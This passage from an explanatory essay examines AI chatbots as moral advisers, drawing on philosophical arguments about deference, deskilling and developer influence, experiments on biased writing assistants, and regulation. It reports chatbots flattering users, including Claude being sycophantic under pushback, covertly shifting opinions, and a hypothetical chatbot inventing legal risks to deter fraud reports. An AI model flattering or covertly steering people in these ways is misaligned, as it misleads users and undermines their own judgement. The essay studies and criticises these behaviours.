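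Sycophancy can change a user's opinion. Cheng and colleagues' definition includes replies that comfort a person by contradicting what she says. If the office worker wrote that she felt guilty, a chatbot that answered "You did what was right for you" would be affirming her action but rejecting her judgement of it, and offering her a more comforting one. The experiments did not compare people who already thought they were right with people who suspected they were wrong, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from strengthening an opinion and how much from replacing one.

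Sycophantic advice also does not necessarily make people more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon, 2026) reports an experiment on economic choices with 1,500 participants and 30 decision settings. The AI's advice leaned towards what each person already favoured, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

Flattering advice can bring people's opinions closer together when it is milder than the opinions it flatters. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (keep quiet about the expenses) to 100 (report him), one person starts at 80 and another at 20, and the chatbot recommends 70 to the first and 30 to the second. If each moves halfway towards the advice, they end at 75 and 25, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 50. Conlon's results suggest that people allow for some flattery on average and still learn something from the advice. But they don't fully allow for it in each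 case, so a more flattering reply still has more effect than a less flattering one.

Advice about a quarrel may leave less room for such moderation. The office worker wants to know whether she was in the wrong, and if the AI simply tells her she wasn't, it gives her no milder position to move towards.

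## When is AI moral influence wrong, and what limits it?

Changing somebody's moral views is not wrong in itself. Parents, teachers and friends do it all the time, and a chatbot that gets the office worker to think about how her colleague felt has probably helped her. Philosophers who object to AI moral advice mostly worry about how it changes people's minds. People may accept verdicts they can't explain, lose practice in judging for themselves, or absorb the principles of whichever company built the chatbot. Some of these objections apply equally to human advice. Researchers have tested labels and warnings as safeguards, with little success, and have hardly tested other safeguards.

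### Three designs for a moral adviser

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers years before ChatGPT. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined an AI that would point out a person's biases and recommend actions based on that person's own values. They argue that an adviser tailored to each user doesn't need people to agree on what is right, which critics of such projects often say they can't do. They also think it would increase users' autonomy, meaning their ability to live by their own values and reasons.

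Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, develop this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People often fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of.
2. They do so because they lack information or time, or because emotions distort their judgement.
3. Software could gather the information and apply a person's own principles to it consistently.
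4. Following its advice would therefore bring her conduct closer to her own values.

The adviser could put questions to a user, store her answers and infer her principles from them. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires in a particular case could choose a version designed with the help of Catholic experts.

The third step is more convincing in the example about cups than in the one about colleagues. The office worker already knows the facts about the expenses, but she cares about both fairness and loyalty and can't tell which matters more here. If she had ranked them in advance, the adviser would be repeating a decision she made before she knew about the case.

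Giubilini and Savulescu expect people to revise their principles when the advice surprises them. Suppose a utilitarian adviser tells someone to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

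Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubt that many people would use the advice this way. Once a user has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject each verdict, and she needn't understand how it follows from them. If the machine broke down, her decisions might be no better than before she used it. Lara and Deckers instead propose an assistant that asks questions, as Socrates did. The user first suggests a solution, and the assistant then tests her facts, her logic and the meaning of her words. It could also warn her that she is too tired to decide well.

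| Design | What it might tell the office worker |
|---|---|
| The machine decides | "Report him." |
| The adviser applies her values | "You ranked fairness above loyalty, so you ought to report him." |
| The assistant asks questions | "You call this stealing. Would you say the same of someone who takes pens home?" |

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2017) proposes a program, between the second and third designs, that presents users with moral arguments drawn from theories such as utilitarianism.

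### What is wrong with deferring?

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Hardly anybody minds relying on a map, but many feel uneasy about relying on an app like this for moral answers. Howell shares this unease and thinks it remains even if moral questions have objective answers and some people are experts on them.

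He distinguishes several kinds of deference, which he finds more troubling as they go down this table:

| Kind of deference | Example |
|---|---|
| Empirical: relying on the adviser for facts | She believes the chatbot when it tells her that firms usually dismiss people for false claims |
| Derivative: letting the adviser weigh one's own values | She values honesty and gratitude, and accepts its verdict on which matters more here |
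| Foundational: taking a new value from the adviser | She never felt any loyalty to her employer, but now thinks she owes it some because the chatbot told her so |

Deference to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is mainly derivative, so it avoids the most serious version of the objection. Deference to an ordinary chatbot may not avoid it, because the user seldom knows whether a verdict rests on her own values or on different ones.

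One explanation for the unease about deferring to a moral adviser is that it is hard to tell whether the adviser is trustworthy. Howell doesn't think this is enough, because most of us can't check a scientist's record either, and we still rely on scientists. He also imagines someone with amnesia who discovers that she used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for her to readopt the belief for that reason alone, even though she has no particular reason to distrust her former self.

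The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that what is missing is moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. Being a good person involves doing the right thing for the right reasons and being able to justify it to others.
2. Both require an understanding of why it is right.
3. Accepting a verdict on somebody's word doesn't provide that understanding.
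4. So a person who defers when she could have thought the matter through misses something important, even if the verdict is correct.

If the office worker reports her colleague only because a chatbot recommended it, she will have little to say when he asks her why, and she won't know what to think about the neighbour's parking permit.

The best reply is that her understanding may matter less than how she treats him. If the adviser is more likely than she is to be right, she could wrong him by insisting on working it out herself. Howell accepts much of this. He thinks that people should often defer if they would otherwise risk doing something wrong, but that reaching the same answer without deferring would have been better.

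Howell's own explanation concerns virtue, and he thinks the problem lies more in the person than in the act of deferring. A person's need to defer may show that she already lacks some virtue, and deferring may then make matters worse. A kind person believes that it is wrong to humiliate people, but she also notices when someone is embarrassed, feels bad about it and wants to stop. Someone who takes the belief from an app may adopt it without acquiring any of these responses. The office worker could accept that she should have spoken to her colleague privately and still fail to notice the next time she embarrasses someone.

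But Howell himself points out that young children must defer to others if they are to become moral agents at all, and that a sociopath should often defer. An ordinary adult with a moral blind spot may be in a similar position, since taking someone's word could be her first step towards seeing the problem herself.

Shannon Vallor objects that people who hand their moral decisions to machines will get less practice at moral judgement and so become worse at it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling. Lara and Deckers use the argument against machines that make people's decisions for them, and add that people who rely on such machines may lose confidence in their own judgement.

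Whether AI advice weakens people's moral skills should depend on how they use it. A chess computer gives people more practice if they play against it, but less if they copy its moves. Vallor's discussion covers upskilling as well as deskilling. Researchers could test the prediction by giving some people a moral adviser for several months, taking it away, and comparing how well they and a control group explain their judgements about new cases. Nobody seems to have done this.

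### Don't we defer to wise friends too?

Most people ask their friends for moral advice, and few philosophers think they should stop. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that advice must have some place in our lives, or there would be no point in reading ethics books or listening to sermons. They answer that the office worker can judge a friend's reasons for herself instead of deferring. If she believes something is wrong only because her friend said so, the objections apply to the friend's advice as much as to a chatbot's.

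Landes and colleagues nevertheless think it is especially inappropriate to defer to a language model, because it generates text from statistical patterns and has no concern for truth. But a source can be worth relying on without caring about truth, as an accurate thermometer is. A better objection is that models' verdicts are unreliable, since they can change when someone merely retells a story in the third person. Friends may be inconsistent too, but no one has tested them on eleven versions of the same quarrel.

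A friend also offers more than a verdict. According to Scientific American's article on moral advice, people who ask for it usually reveal something personal, and often want closeness more than instruction. The article also warns against assuming that experts make the best advisers. In experiments with a word-search game, people advised by the top scorers did no better than people advised by low scorers. Similarly, a model that reasons well about ethics may not be good at helping someone else do so. These are good reasons to ask a friend as well as a chatbot, as the article recommends, but they don't show that asking a chatbot is wrong.

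### Moral engineering

Lyu and colleagues make a charge that applies to developers and not to friends:

1. Developers give models moral principles so that the models will behave well.
2. The models express those principles in conversation.
3. The conversations move users towards the same principles.
4. So a developer who tries to make a model ethical also shapes its users' morals, often without their knowledge.

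Lyu and colleagues call this covert moral engineering. They ask who should choose the principles and whether models should adopt each user's ethical framework instead.

Their experiments support the third step only for chatbots that argued consistently from a single moral theory through 20 dilemmas. Most commercial chatbots express a mixture of values, and most conversations aren't about dilemmas. The experiments therefore show that a developer might be able to change users' principles, but they don't measure how much today's models do so.

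A developer could reply that leaving the principles out wouldn't remove the influence, because a model would still pick up moral leanings from its training text and from the people who rate its answers. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama models suggests that this has already happened, since ordinary chatbot training seems to have introduced a bias towards inaction that presumably nobody wanted. Accidental influence isn't obviously better than deliberate influence.

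Schools, churches and newspapers also shape people's morals, but chatbots are unusual because a few people at one company can influence millions of users, who may not know what principles the chatbot follows and have no say in them. Developers could partly address this by publishing the principles and letting users choose between different advisers, though users would still have to know enough to choose well.

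Adapting to each user's values raises another problem, because some people have terrible values. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that experts install "moral filters" so that the adviser never recommends, for example, killing or stealing. They argue that liberal societies already enforce such basic rules on people who disagree with them. This argument is a reasonable defence of a rule against theft, but it is much weaker for abortion or the duties of adult children, where somebody would have to choose the experts and people who disagreed with the choice could make the same complaint as before.

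### One adviser for millions of people

Lara and Deckers, following John Stuart Mill, argue that moral progress depends on dissent. Many people in the nineteenth century accepted slavery. If everyone had obeyed a machine that decided moral questions by the values of the time, nobody would have challenged those values. Lara and Deckers are writing about machines that make people's decisions for them, but advice could also reduce dissent, to a lesser degree.

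Suppose 100 people face the office worker's problem, and half of them would report the colleague if they got no advice. Suppose also that advice makes one in ten people change their decision.

| Where people get advice | Change to reporting | Change to keeping quiet | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 friends, half on each side | 5 | 5 | 50 to 50 |
| One chatbot that always advises reporting | 10 | 0 | 60 to 40 |

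The chatbot is no more persuasive than the friends. It moves the group because all its influence goes in one direction, whereas the friends' influence cancels out.

Chatbots don't all give the same advice, and a single model's verdicts vary with the wording of the question. This variation should slow any narrowing of opinion, but it is a poor substitute for dissent, because a person who gets the less common answer by phrasing a question oddly hasn't met anyone who believes that answer and will defend it.

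A loss of moral diversity can be an improvement, as it has been with opinion about slavery. Lara and Deckers worry that if each moral theory had its own machine, people would give up trying to reach agreement. Narrowing seems harmful mainly when people converge because they heard the same adviser, rather than because they found its reasons good. If so, the worry about diversity depends partly on the worry about deference. There is little evidence so far on whether AI advice narrows moral views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found no detectable narrowing in people's written advice, but no study seems to have followed the moral views of a whole population.

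### Can an adviser be neutral?

Lara and Deckers want an assistant that isn't biased towards any particular values or ethical theory. Several of the functions they give it would make this difficult:

- It would ask users to find one ultimate standard that makes all their moral judgements consistent. People who think that happiness and respect for others are separate values, with no higher standard to settle conflicts between them, would have to defend or abandon a respectable philosophical position.
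- It would tell users when their opinion departs from common sense or the law. An early opponent of slavery would have received that message often.
- It would draw on experts to clarify words such as "person" and "death". Lara and Deckers admit that these words have strong moral elements and several interpretations.

Questions can also favour one side. "What would dismissal do to his family?" leads the office worker towards keeping quiet, while "What do your honest colleagues lose?" leads her towards reporting. Asking both would be fairer, but someone would still have chosen which two considerations to raise.

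The questioning assistant could influence users at least as much as one that gives verdicts. Lara and Deckers expect it to be more persuasive than advice from other people, partly because users would feel that the decision was their own. They also suggest that giving it a personality similar to the user's could increase trust. If its questions were slanted, these features would make the slant harder to notice.

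Complete neutrality therefore seems impossible. Some advisers can still be more even-handed than others, and developers can disclose the assumptions behind their advisers.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that advice comes from an AI, but in most experiments doing so has made little or no difference to how much the advice influences them.

A more specific warning can tell people that the AI favours one side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested such a warning in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

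In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others used an editor in which GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words, all favouring the tests. They could accept a suggestion by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the effect probably didn't come only from learning new arguments. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions they saw, about 30%, ended up closer to the AI's position. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because people who reject every suggestion may differ in other ways from those who wrote alone.

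The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions again moved people towards the position the suggestions supported, while the control group's opinions stayed the same. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

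The experiment divided about 1,100 people between four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the warnings. But the warnings clearly didn't solve the problem. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. People who don't notice a slant in what they are reading may not know how to act on a warning about it. Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear next to the biased text as people write.

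These results may not carry over to moral advice. The participants were writing their own arguments, and one possible explanation is that people infer their opinions from what they have just written. That wouldn't happen to the office worker when she reads a chatbot's reply, although it might if she used an AI to help draft her report to the finance team. Researchers also know little about how writing with AI changes the way people think through a subject, so Bhat and Naaman (2026) interviewed 19 people about their experience of it for *Reactive Writers*. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the effect of the suggestions only in the short term, so it may fade.

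### Balance, silence and questions

Other safeguards would change the advice itself. A chatbot could **present both sides**, giving the office worker the best arguments for reporting her colleague and for keeping quiet. Teachers used software this way long before chatbots. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned patient who wanted doctors to stop treating him. The program repeatedly asked users whether the doctors should grant his request, and showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and his doctor that might make them reconsider.

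Nobody seems to have tested whether two-sided moral advice influences people less than a verdict does. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI presented several perspectives, but they did not compare it with one that gave verdicts. Balance can mislead when one side has a much stronger case. A reply that gave equal space to the arguments for and against cheating a dying relative would be worse than saying plainly that it is wrong.

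A chatbot could also **decline to judge**. This has not been tested directly either, and it may well still influence people's opinions. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. If the office worker asks whether she was wrong to embarrass her colleague and the chatbot avoids the question, she may conclude that she wasn't. Refusing also leaves people who have nobody else to ask without advice.

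Lara and Deckers propose that AI systems **ask questions instead of giving verdicts**, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues' study, in which students' final decisions depended little on whether their AI teammate questioned their assumptions or encouraged agreement. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment was persuasive even though its instructions described it as neutral, which suggests that an AI's manner alone is not a reliable safeguard.

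A fair test would randomly assign people to receive a verdict, a set of questions or no advice about the same dilemma. Some weeks later, they would judge a new case without help and explain their answers. If the Socratic approach works as Lara and Deckers hope, the people who received questions should give better explanations than the others, whichever side they take.

The last proposal is to **teach people about AI and ethics**. Warnings about AI didn't work for writing assistants, but a longer course might do more, particularly if students practised spotting weak arguments and saw the same model defend opposite verdicts. Teaching ethics could also help, because people who reason well about moral questions are better placed to judge the reasons a chatbot gives. No one appears to have tested whether such a course changes how people respond to AI moral advice.

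### What developers and the law require

Developers have begun to address users' autonomy in the documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within limits. This resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's design, in which an adviser works from the user's values within moral filters. Lyu and colleagues' question remains open, because OpenAI sets the limits.

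Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than an individual doing the same. The constitution doesn't forbid Claude to disagree with users or give an opinion.

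Both documents describe what the companies want, which isn't evidence of what their models do. For example, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people, but Claude can be sycophantic when they push back.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some kinds of influence. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- They use techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
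- They materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- They cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

A separate rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation.

Suppose the office worker's employer supplied a chatbot that secretly discouraged staff from reporting fraud by inventing legal risks. The ban could well apply if the result was serious enough. It wouldn't apply to a chatbot that openly advised her to keep quiet and gave honest reasons, even if the advice was bad. Flattery is harder to classify, because a model can flatter people even if nobody designed it to manipulate them, and the damage to a friendship may not count as significant harm.

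The ban is also poorly suited to moral engineering. It concerns distorted decisions that lead to significant harm, whereas Lyu and colleagues fear a gradual change in what millions of people think is right. A company could cause such a change with accurate statements and sensible arguments, perhaps without any user making a harmful decision.
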